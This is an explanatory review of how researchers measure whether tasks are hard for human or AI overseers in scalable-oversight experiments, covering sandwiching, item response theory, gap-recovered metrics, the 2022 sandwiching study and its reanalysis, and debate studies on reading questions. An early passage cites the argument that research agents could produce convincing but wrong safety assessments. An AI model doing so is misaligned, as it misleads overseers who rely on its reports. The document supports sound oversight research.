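# How to Measure Whether a Task Is Hard for Its Overseer

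## What it means for a task to be hard for an overseer

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can reliably judge the work of more capable AI systems. The meaning of the term has shifted a little. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making limited human supervision go far enough in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the problem of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to ...", where the supervisor's competence is also in doubt.

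The problem arises because companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. This works while raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the user's instructions. The alignment researcher Jan Leike illustrated the same worry with a graph in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of tasks that systems can do, but the difficulty of tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it.

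The worry has become more practical as AI agents take over research work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that agents that don't intend sabotage could still produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, because much of alignment research consists of tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers have proposed several oversight protocols as remedies, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments. Their tasks must be too hard for the overseer to judge without help, or the oversight method has nothing to contribute, but someone must be able to judge the answers so that the experimenter can score the result.

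Leike turned this into a list of requirements. A test task should come from the real world and be difficult enough that people need assistance to evaluate it, and there must be some way to know who was right. The list is hard to satisfy because real tasks that people cannot evaluate tend to come without an answer key.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed getting around this difficulty by "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group supplies the standard for judging that work.

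Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it continued a prompt as a random internet user would. Bowman and colleagues, who took up the example, add that such a model has also memorised debunked research and uninformed social media posts. In a sandwiching experiment, non-clinicians would try to get only sound advice from the model without consulting a clinician or a medical book. Clinicians would score the results at the end.

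The setup has three parties. The non-expert understands what the task is and wants it done well, but lacks some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of that skill or knowledge but does not apply it reliably. The expert can judge the work and honestly tries to. Cotra's other examples include people who cannot code overseeing a model that writes software, and people with English and a French dictionary overseeing a translator. In the discussion under her post, she endorsed a strict reading of the expert's role, in which training uses neither experts nor any data from them. The exercise is practice for a time when no human expert is good enough, and a technique that relied on experts would fail then.

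Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts then compare it with a model prepared under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and start again, hoping to find one that works the first time without expert feedback. For the first sandwiching experiment, they relaxed this design in two ways, by holding the model fixed and by scoring against existing answer keys instead of using live experts. Using answer keys makes experiments far cheaper, but nobody observes what an expert could have got out of the model, so the expert side of the comparison is partly missing.

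Leike thought sandwiching was a good idea but limited to tasks for which trustworthy experts exist. He preferred to take a real answer, plant a subtle flaw in it, and test whether evaluators can find it. The experimenter then knows where the error is without being an expert. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, as members of his audience pointed out, or evaluators may recognise them as planted. A commenter on Cotra's post raised a different objection to sandwiching, comparing the non-expert to a business owner who doesn't know the law and is drawing up a contract with a lawyer. A lawyer brought in to mark the contract would not be a sufficient expert, because the right answer depends partly on what the owner wants, which the lawyer doesn't know.

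### A relation between an item and an overseer

Everything else here depends on an idea from another comment on the same post. The commenter wrote that an easy way to obtain non-experts is to take people who could solve the task and give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. This makes the task hard for them, even though neither the task nor the people have changed.

Difficulty, then, belongs to a pair. One member is an item: a question, a proof, a piece of code, together with whatever answer is up for judgement. The other is an overseer, which means a person, panel or AI model along with the time, tools and information allowed. The difficulty of the item for that overseer is a probability:

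P(wrong judgement | item, overseer, time, tools, information)

The error rate on a set of items is the average of this probability over the set. The claim "graduate chemistry is hard" leaves out most of the conditions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about people who ask AI systems to build software. These users are weak supervisors partly because they lack expertise, and partly because stating exactly what they want and checking a long output would take more time and effort than they can spend.

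The same care applies when the overseer is a machine. Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often use a weaker language model in place of the non-expert. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) did this, and its weakest judge was Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Applying Gemma 7B's error rate to people requires a further argument.

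An average error rate can also hide how difficulty varies between questions. Suppose an overseer gets a quarter of two-option questions wrong. She may have a 25% chance of error on every question, or she may know half of the answers and guess the rest at random. In the second case, help can improve her accuracy only on the half she guesses, so an average over all the questions will show half of the improvement on those.

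Error rates above chance are a separate problem. If three overseers judge a two-option item independently and the majority decides, an individual error probability of 40% falls to 35%, but one of 60% rises to 65%. Adding overseers therefore helps when they are merely unsure and hurts when something misleads them, which is what Bowkis and colleagues mean by systematic flaws. They also distinguish hard judgements from vague ones. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people decide it easily and correctly.

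### Solving and checking

An overseer may be unable to produce a correct answer, or unable to tell whether someone else's answer is correct. Cotra wanted models to do a task better than the non-experts could and, ideally, better than they could recognise without help. The second demand is much stronger, and in the discussion of her post she argued that no published work had yet met it.

Go is hard to play well, and yet the result is easy to judge. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human, and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. But anybody who knows the rules can see who won, which is why Cotra did not count Go as an interesting test of oversight.

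Leike relies on the principle that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and shoppers can choose a phone they could never have built. A programmer who would have missed a bug can often confirm it once another system has pointed to the line. He grants some exceptions, such as that signing one's own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. His bug example covers only errors that someone has pointed out, and certifying that a large program has no others may be harder than writing it was.

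Most oversight experiments use multiple-choice questions, which make it hard to tell solving from checking. A judge solves a question by working out the answer alone, and checks an AI system's answer by reading it with its argument and accepting or rejecting it. Either way, the judge's response is a choice of one option. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, for instance, the judge answers the question directly, which measures solving. To conclude from this baseline that checking is hard, we have to assume that questions that are hard to solve are also hard to check.

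Researchers have, in practice, used six kinds of definition:

- Error rate: count how often a stated overseer gets the items wrong.
- Withheld information or time: start from a task the overseer could manage, and remove the source text or the hours needed to read it.
- Expert time: record how long a skilled person takes to complete the task.
- Human ratings: ask people to grade how difficult each item is.
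- Item response theory (IRT): infer the difficulty of items and the ability of respondents together, from the record of who answered what correctly.
- Verification asymmetry: compare the effort or accuracy of solving with that of checking.

An error rate directly estimates the probability defined above. Expert time and human ratings are proxies for it, so anyone who uses them has to show that they track it for the overseer in question.

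### One scale for everybody

IRT is the most ambitious entry on the list, because it promises a difficulty for each item that does not depend on who happened to take the test. Its simplest model bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Each respondent has an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. On an item of difficulty 1, a respondent of ability 0 has a chance of 1/(1 + e), or 27%, and a respondent of ability 2 has a chance of 73%.

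The respondent here has to be the overseer under particular conditions, such as the time available, so a reader with five minutes and the same reader with an hour count as two respondents with separate abilities. The formula then implies that the extra time raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item. That seems unlikely, since some items call for patient reading and others for a fact the reader never learned.

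The Rasch model assumes that if item A is less difficult than item B, every respondent, strong or weak, is more likely to succeed on A than on B. Psychometricians call this invariant item ordering. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, a study of a reasoning test, explains that this property makes total scores easier to interpret, because two people with the same total will tend to have succeeded on the same items.

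A model that gives each person one ability and each subject one difficulty can't describe two specialists with opposite strengths. Suppose a chemist answers 90% of chemistry questions and 30% of tax-law questions correctly, and a tax lawyer does the reverse. Chemistry would need the lower difficulty to fit the chemist's answers and the higher one to fit the lawyer's. In the pooled record, each specialist is right 60% of the time and each subject draws 60% correct answers, so the model assigns both people the same ability and both subjects the same difficulty. It then predicts 60% accuracy in all four cases, and each prediction is off by 30 percentage points.

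*Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research* reports from experience with data that a whole set of items rarely has the same order of difficulty for everyone. More elaborate IRT models let the order vary with ability, but comparing two items' difficulty numbers then no longer shows which is harder for a particular person. Assuming a common order seems especially risky in oversight experiments, because researchers deliberately choose an overseer that lacks something specific that the supervised system has.

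### Protocols and the level of chance

Two arrangements recur in these experiments, debate and consultancy. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who decides which answer is correct. A capable opponent is meant to expose falsehoods that the judge would have missed. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer while the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits this protocol to Julian Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate.

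The experimenter normally tells the consultant which answer to defend, and assigns the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a simulation of the worst case, in which training on human feedback has rewarded right and wrong answers alike. They concede that it probably makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. This is closer to what happens when somebody asks a chatbot a question.

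A judge's score means different things in ordinary and open consultancy. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% in ordinary consultancy, however good the consultant is, but matches the consultant's accuracy in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose the right answer to 84% of the text questions that came without an article, so a judge could have scored 84% on those questions in open consultancy by accepting every answer without checking it.

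The number of options matters for a similar reason. Guessing yields 25% accuracy with four options and 50% with two, so 60% is respectable on a four-option test but poor on a two-option one. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, 60% accuracy means they know 47% of the answers on the four-option test and 20% on the two-option test.

Kenton and colleagues cut multiple-choice questions down to two options, the correct answer and one wrong answer drawn at random. This change can halve an overseer's error rate even though she knows no more than before. If she can rule out one of the three wrong answers to a four-option question and has to guess among the rest, she is right a third of the time. On the two-option version, there is a one-in-three chance that the remaining wrong answer is the one she can rule out, and otherwise she guesses, so she is right two-thirds of the time.

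The Rasch formula doesn't account for guessing, so its predicted chance of success approaches zero as items get harder. A common fix adds a floor equal to the chance of guessing correctly. The respondent of ability 0 facing an item of difficulty 1 then has a 45% chance of success with four answer options and 63% with two, instead of 27%.

### Three tests of success

After choosing the tasks, an experimenter has to decide what counts as success for the oversight method. The weakest standard is that the overseer does better with help than without it. Meeting this standard shows that the help was useful, but an overseer who copied the model's answers would also meet it whenever the model did better than the unaided overseer.

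A stricter test is whether the overseer does better than the model alone. An overseer who does so has caught some of the model's errors or drawn out knowledge the model did not apply by itself. Bowman and colleagues reported both comparisons in their first experiment.

The remaining test asks how much of the possible improvement a method delivers. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weak ones and defined the "performance gap recovered" as

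(score with the method − lower baseline) / (upper reference score − lower baseline)

A value of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means the method reached the upper score. In the experiments, the baseline was the weak model's score, and the upper score came from the strong model trained on reference answers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, plain training typically recovered about half of the gap between the two scores. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%.

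This measure is the most informative of the three and the most sensitive to how the experimenter made the task hard. If an overseer scores 50% alone and 75% with help, against an upper score of 90%, the method has recovered 25 points out of 40, or 63% of the gap. If a shorter time limit lowers her score alone to 30% and help still brings her to 75%, the gap recovered rises to 75%, although the resulting supervision is no more accurate than before. The measure is also unstable when the gap is narrow. With a baseline of 85% and an upper score of 90% on a hundred questions, a single question changes the gap recovered by 20 percentage points.

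A result from Zhou and colleagues shows how much a method's measured gain depends on the baseline. They built a system that asks a non-expert a long series of simple questions about the website they want, then writes a requirements document. In the main tests, another AI model played the non-expert, and the score was the share of requirements in a hidden target document that the finished document met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, free-form conversation scored 0.359 and the structured questions scored 0.554, an improvement of 54%. That closed 30% of the gap between free-form conversation and a perfect score of 1. But Google's own coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, and measured from that baseline, the structured questions closed 17% of the gap.

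## Error rates: the first sandwiching experiment and its reanalysis

In the first sandwiching experiment, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2022, Bowman and colleagues used error rates to show that their tasks were hard. They looked for tasks on which careful people did badly alone and much better with a language model's help, and found two. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation for the results on one of these tasks. Their explanation depends on what produces a moderate average error rate.

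### Exam questions and timed stories

The exam questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option questions taken mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. They were hard because participants lacked some of the knowledge needed to answer them. As far as Bowman and colleagues knew, nobody had given MMLU questions to human participants before. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. These were hard because participants had only five minutes to answer with the text on the screen, and reading a text takes 15 to 30 minutes.

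Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each of them answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. Participants could talk to it however they liked and could restart the conversation at any point, which was useful because the assistant rarely went back on a mistake once it had made one. At the end they picked an answer, rated their confidence and then saw the reference answer.

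Bowman and colleagues showed participants the reference answers so that they could learn which of their strategies had worked. Nobody can do this in real oversight, and the paper calls it a departure from the design. The feedback seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. All participants did the assisted questions first, so any practice effect would have favoured the unaided score.

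For comparison, the researchers ran the model by itself in several ways. In the simplest, they took the answer letter the model rated most probable. In the most elaborate, the model wrote 20 pieces of step-by-step reasoning, a scoring model picked the best one, and the assistant based its answer on that.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
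| Unaided people, vote of four | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, most probable letter | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, after five solved examples | 61.9% | – |
| Model, best of 20 pieces of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with model, vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks. Without the model, the same people scored 18 points lower on MMLU and 28 points lower on QuALITY.

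MMLU's creators supposed, without testing any experts, that a committee of experts would score 90%. The 93.5% expert score for QuALITY is the best known result for teams of people who read without a time limit, so the "expert" there is an ordinary educated reader with enough time.

The participants' notes give some idea of how they got their results. On MMLU they came to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked the model about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting in between, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY they asked for a quotation containing the answer and then searched for it in the text in front of them, which was a real check that took little effort.

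On MMLU, participants had nothing comparable to search, and cross-examining the model could fail. One question asked which leadership style had got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his co-workers. The participant answering it asked the model in one fresh conversation whether it was the laissez-faire style, and in another whether it was the authoritarian one. The model firmly denied both, and the participant chose "democratic", but the reference answer was "authoritarian". Restarting the conversation can reveal that a model is unsure, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

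With the model's help, participants' average stated confidence on MMLU also rose, from 54% to 80%. The four people's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### The participants who scored too well

The human averages in the table cover four participants per task because Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group of five. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided, while the others averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants did better alone than the model did in any version. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but concluded from their other dealings with the two that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

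Including these two people raises the unaided average to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The error rate falls from 43% to 37% on MMLU and from 51% to 43% on QuALITY. The average person still scores below the model's best on both tasks, but on MMLU the margin shrinks from eight points to three, and a different sample of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

If "hard" means hard for a stated overseer, there is a good case for leaving these two people out. The questions were not hard for them, so an experiment with them as overseers would have tested something else. Bowman and colleagues give this reason, but they also list the exclusion as a limitation because it makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help. The exclusion's main weakness is that they applied the criterion after seeing the relevant scores, when a short qualifying test on other questions would have served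 the same purpose in advance.

Choosing a different overseer weakens the MMLU result more. Bowman and colleagues also combined the four remaining participants' answers into a vote that gave more weight to confident answers. Unaided, this panel scored 66.0%, and the best version of the model scored 65.6%. The model was more capable on MMLU than the average participant but no more capable than the panel, so the experiment did not meet the sandwiching condition with the panel as overseer. A panel that included the person who scored 84% would probably have beaten the model.

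The panel still improved from 66% to 78% with the model's help. But this gain shows that two sources of roughly equal quality are better than one, which is not the claim scalable oversight depends on.

QuALITY still meets the conditions for sandwiching. Four people's combined votes scored 50.0%, hardly better than one person's 48.6% and far below the model's 66.9%. Presumably adding people doesn't help much when none of them has had time to read the story.

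### How much of the gap the help closed

With the published expert estimates as the upper reference score, the gap recovered comes out as follows for each overseer and baseline.

| Overseer | Lower baseline | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Own unaided score | 55% | 63% |
| One person | Best model score | 40% | 37% |
| Vote of four | Own unaided score | 50% | 83% |
| Vote of four | Best model score | 51% | 72% |

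For one person, the result is better on QuALITY when measured from the unaided score, and slightly better on MMLU when measured from the model's score. The upper reference also affects the result. If experts would have scored 85% on these MMLU questions, the 55% in the first row becomes 65%, and at 95% it becomes 48%.

Leaving out the two strong participants, by contrast, has little effect on the measured benefit of the model's help. If each had scored the same with the model as alone, including them would lower the first row from 55% to 53% on MMLU and from 63% to 61% on QuALITY. The exclusion has a much larger effect on whether the questions count as hard.

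The model baseline is the least stable of these numbers because it depends on how the researchers ask for an answer. In the table of accuracies, better prompting raised the model's MMLU score from 57.2% to 65.6% and cut the assisted person's lead from 18 points to 10. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) shows a larger effect. In that study, 650 people answered MMLU questions alone and with one of two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On high-school mathematics, people scored 41% alone and 70% to 73% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 49% when it saw five solved examples and had to reply with a single letter, but 85% when it could write out its answer. People with GPT-4o therefore beat the model alone by more than 20 points or lost to it by at least 12, depending only on the format of the model's reply.

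Bowman and colleagues' plainest baseline resembles the single-letter format, and their most elaborate one is closer to free writing. They note that participants seemed to get the model to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer in the baselines. Part of the 10-point lead may therefore come from participants prompting the model better rather than judging its answers better. A stronger automatic prompt might have closed the rest of the lead, but no one tested one on that 2022 model.

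### Known items inside a moderate average

An unaided score of 57% on four-option questions could mean that participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. They would guess about a quarter of those correctly, which adds 14 points.

Someone in that situation has an easy way to score well with a model's help. She answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the others. Her accuracy is then

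known share + (1 − known share) × (model's accuracy on the rest)

With a known share of 43% and a model that is right 57.2% of the time, this comes to 75.6%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%.

The prediction is less certain than its close match to the result suggests. It rises to 80% if the model was as good in conversation as its best automatic version, and it falls if the model did worse on the questions that people did not know, which is likely. On QuALITY, the same formula gives 72% or 77%, depending on which model score is used, against an observed 76.8%. The calculation establishes that a strategy without checking could have produced gains as large as those Bowman and colleagues reported, but not that the participants used one.

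The formula assumes that each person knew some of the answers and had no idea about others, which can be tested using participants' confidence ratings. They rated their confidence on a five-point scale from 25% (pure chance) to certainty. On MMLU, the share of right answers at each level of unaided confidence differed from the stated confidence by only 6 percentage points on average. Answers that people marked as certain were therefore right much more often than answers they marked as guesses, so people were not equally unsure of every question. Chang and colleagues found the same tendency within each of their five subjects. People were worse at comparing their confidence across subjects, and those who felt very confident about a physics question did slightly worse than those who felt only somewhat confident about elementary mathematics.

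The vote scores also give some indication of how much the participants' knowledge and mistakes overlapped. If each of the four MMLU participants had had a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others and with no wrong option more tempting than the rest, a simple vote would have scored about 74%. If all four had known the answers to exactly the same questions and guessed at the others, it would have scored about 57%. The vote actually scored 66%, which suggests that they shared much of their knowledge, or many of their mistakes, but not all. On QuALITY, four independent voters would have scored about 62%, and the panel scored 50%. With 100 questions, these figures can be off by five points or so, so the MMLU comparison is suggestive and the QuALITY one is somewhat firmer.

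The participant who scored 84% answered the same questions as the other four. By the same correction for guessing, that participant knew 79% of the answers, while the others knew 43%. The group's 37% error rate therefore combines an error rate of 16% for one person with an error rate of 43% for the other four. Each person's rate also combines questions they knew with questions they guessed.

The inference holds for MMLU, where the average error rate was moderate even though the overseer could answer many of the questions without help. The evidence is weaker for QuALITY, where unaided confidence was poorly calibrated, differing from the share of right answers by 17 points on average.

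### The reanalysis

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the conversations. They obtained Bowman and colleagues' data and data from a replication, and counted the messages participants sent to the model before answering.

On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with wrong answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. If participants who sent one message were right 80% of the time, those who sent five would be right about 75% of the time by the original estimate and 68% by the replication's. Participants who had restarted the conversation at least once were also less accurate, although restarting was one of the techniques they had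 recommended.

Based on this, Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. Someone who does this can outscore both the unaided person and the unaided model without judging whether an argument is sound. The abstract of the published version of *Confirmation bias* presents this suggestion first.

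The correlation between long conversations and wrong answers appears in both datasets, but other explanations fit it equally well. Hard questions lead to both. Participants may have done their most careful checking in the long conversations, and might have done even worse without it. A short conversation doesn't show that the participant knew the answer either, since the model may have given a convincing reply at once.

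Bowman and colleagues used different questions for the unaided and assisted conditions, so they have no record of what a person would have answered alone on any assisted question. Without that record, we can't separate the questions the person knew from those on which they deferred. The statistical tests also treat 399 answers as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions, which probably makes the original result seem more certain than it is.

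The QuALITY results are also hard to explain by deference. The number of messages on QuALITY had no clear relation to accuracy in either dataset, yet people with the model beat the model alone by as much as they did on MMLU. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their suggestion does not explain this, and think people and the model may have contributed different skills. The participants' habit of searching the text for the model's quotations would be one example.

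Chang and colleagues collected the kind of data that was missing in one of their conditions, where people answered each question alone and then again with the chatbot. With the chatbot, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In a pilot study on mathematics, the researchers looked at 66 cases in which a person changed a wrong answer to a right one. In 63 of them, the new answer was the one the chatbot had given. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from adopting the model's answers, but the count does not show whether people examined those answers first or simply copied them.

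### Questions that few people knew

Recchia and colleagues also ran a new experiment, Study 1, in which they tried to remove prior knowledge. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The law questions came from a preparation book for the American bar exam, and the participants were in Britain.

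Every question had two options. Participants first stated how probable they thought each option was. They then talked to the model (GPT-3.5, according to the paper's account of its methods) and stated their probabilities again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. The instructions warned that the model was right most of the time but not always, and included the strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants.

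The researchers chose 48 questions per subject in advance so that exactly 75% of the model's direct answers would be correct. They gave each participant three questions the model had answered correctly and one it had not.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants could have expected about that score if they had pressed the button that put the original question to the model and copied the reply each time. Both their gain and their shortfall against the model were statistically significant. The help therefore met the weakest standard of success, improvement over the unaided overseer, but not the stricter standard of improvement over the model alone.

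Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Since overall accuracy was 71%, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly, and so got wrong about 18% of the questions that the model had right. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overruling it raises accuracy only if the share of its errors that people correct is more than three times the share of its right answers that they replace with wrong ones. Since participants did this with about 18% of its right answers, they would have had to correct more than 54% of its errors to beat it.

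The researchers read the conversations behind the 72 rescues and found that in 40 of them, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. This is the skill that oversight needs, and it appeared in about a fifth of the cases where the model had been wrong. In another 20 rescues, the model had simply supported the right answer this time. In four, the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In six, the participant had got nothing useful from the model. In the last two, one participant already knew the answer and one consulted an outside source.

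When the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read an argument for each option were more accurate than those who had not. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the preregistered test showed no significant benefit from the arguments. Only the group without arguments was clearly less accurate than the model, which scored 75%.

A plausible reason for the overall failure is that the participants knew too little to improve much on the model's answers. If they guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, their 55% accuracy on two-option questions means they knew 10% of the answers. If they had followed the strategy perfectly, answering what they knew and copying the model on the rest, the formula predicts they would have scored 77.5%, only 2.5 points above the model. On Bowman and colleagues' MMLU questions, the same strategy could have put people 18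 points above the plainest version of the model and 15 above the best. In both experiments, the possible lead is roughly the share of answers people knew multiplied by the model's error rate, and both were small in Study 1.

Participants could also have been misled by feeling that they knew an answer. Before seeing any help, they were right on 60% of the questions where they claimed to be doing more than guessing. The model was right 75% of the time, so participants who backed their hunches against it would have lowered their scores.

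Selective deference can be a good method. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people and AI do better together when their errors differ and there is a way to exploit the difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) applied this to checking factual claims. They combined an AI system's ratings with people's according to how confident the AI system was, and the combination did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues object that this advantage depends on people knowing things the model does not, and models keep learning more. By 2024, GPT-4o scored 84% on MMLU, according to a leaderboard that Chang and colleagues cite. This matched the score of the participant whom Bowman and colleagues had left out for being too good. With a model that accurate, people who knew 43% of the answers could gain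 about 7 points from selective deference, less than half the gain possible in 2022.

### What else differed between the two experiments

Study 1 differed from the 2022 experiment in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing them does not establish that help from a model works on moderately difficult questions and fails on hard ones.

Participants in the two studies had very different amounts of practice. Bowman and colleagues worked with a handful of people who each answered 100 questions with the model and saw the reference answer every time. Recchia and colleagues' participants answered four questions each and never learned whether they had been right. Four questions give someone little chance to learn which of a model's statements to trust. The 0.7% improvement in the 2022 experiment suggests that the feedback mattered little, but it compares the first 50 questions with the last 50, and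 most of the learning may have happened in the first ten.

The researchers also treated strong participants differently. Bowman and colleagues removed the best performer from each group. Recchia and colleagues planned to admit only people with no professional experience of law or medicine and no knowledge of Lojban, but too few of the people they had screened came back, so they opened the study to others. Some participants may therefore have known more than the design intended, which would have made it easier for them to beat the model.

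The scoring method in Study 1 lowered participants' scores both before and after the conversation. An answer counted as correct only if the participant gave the correct option a probability above 50%, so an answer of exactly 50% was marked wrong, whereas a forced choice would have been right half the time. We can't tell how much of the four-point shortfall this explains without knowing how many answers were undecided.

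Participants in Study 1 committed to a first guess before they saw anything from the model. This difference should have favoured them, but they still fell short. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people and AI systems did worse together when people saw the AI system's answer before trying the problem themselves.

Recchia and colleagues caution in the March 2026 abstract of *Confirmation bias* that their null results apply to the simple protocols and settings they tested, and that little can be concluded from them about scalable oversight in general. A second study in the same paper, in which people researched the model's answers online, also found no benefit from the extra help it tested.

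Model strength is the only difference whose effect can be isolated, because Chang and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots. With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, people using the chatbot were more accurate than the chatbot alone on 44% of the questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on 15% and less accurate on 57%. The questions and participant pool were the same, so a stronger model was enough to turn people's slight advantage into a clear disadvantage.

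## Withheld information and unfamiliar subjects: debates before human and AI judges

Hiding the text that contains the answers ensures that participants don't already know them. Recchia and colleagues instead chose obscure subjects, which cannot guarantee this. Anyone who has read a short story can say why its hero turned back, but a judge who has not read it must rely on what others tell her. Without their help, her error rate on two-option questions is close to 50%.

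Researchers call this information asymmetry. Several groups have used it to test debate on questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset from the first sandwiching experiment. The early studies found no benefit from debate, but the later ones found a large benefit after researchers stopped showing judges the story.

### From ninety seconds with the story to none

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges only 90 seconds with the full story to choose between two answers. They hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as evidence. The judges, who were crowd workers, saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts for both answers, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments.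 On about half of the questions, those with the most thoroughly tested wrong options, accuracy rose from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3% with excerpts, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

The time limit may not have been the main source of difficulty. In pilot tests, judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In the main experiment, workers who had only the story answered after a median of 69 seconds, before the time was up. They earned 15 cents per question and 40 cents more for a right answer, so some probably decided further searching wasn't worth the effort.

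Other people's errors were also a poor guide to difficulty. Some questions had a wrong option that had fooled at least three of five readers in an earlier test, which gave them less time and four options. Others had a wrong option that only unhurried readers had singled out as tempting. With the story alone, hurried judges got 70.2% of the first kind right and 62.5% of the second, even though the first kind should have been harder for them. The researchers had no compelling explanation.

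They suspected that debate needs rebuttals, which their writers had not provided. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counterarguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and excerpts, and 72.8% when they also had arguments. After the added round, they answered 74.8% correctly without arguments and 72.2% with them. On the remaining questions, judges answered wrongly or abstained. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

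In both studies, the judges who saw no arguments still had the debaters' excerpts, so "no benefit" means that the arguments didn't help judges beyond what the excerpts did. In the first study, judges with excerpts and arguments did one to five points better than judges with only the story, depending on the kind of question. Later studies compared debate with no help at all, so they counted the value of the excerpts as part of the value of debate.

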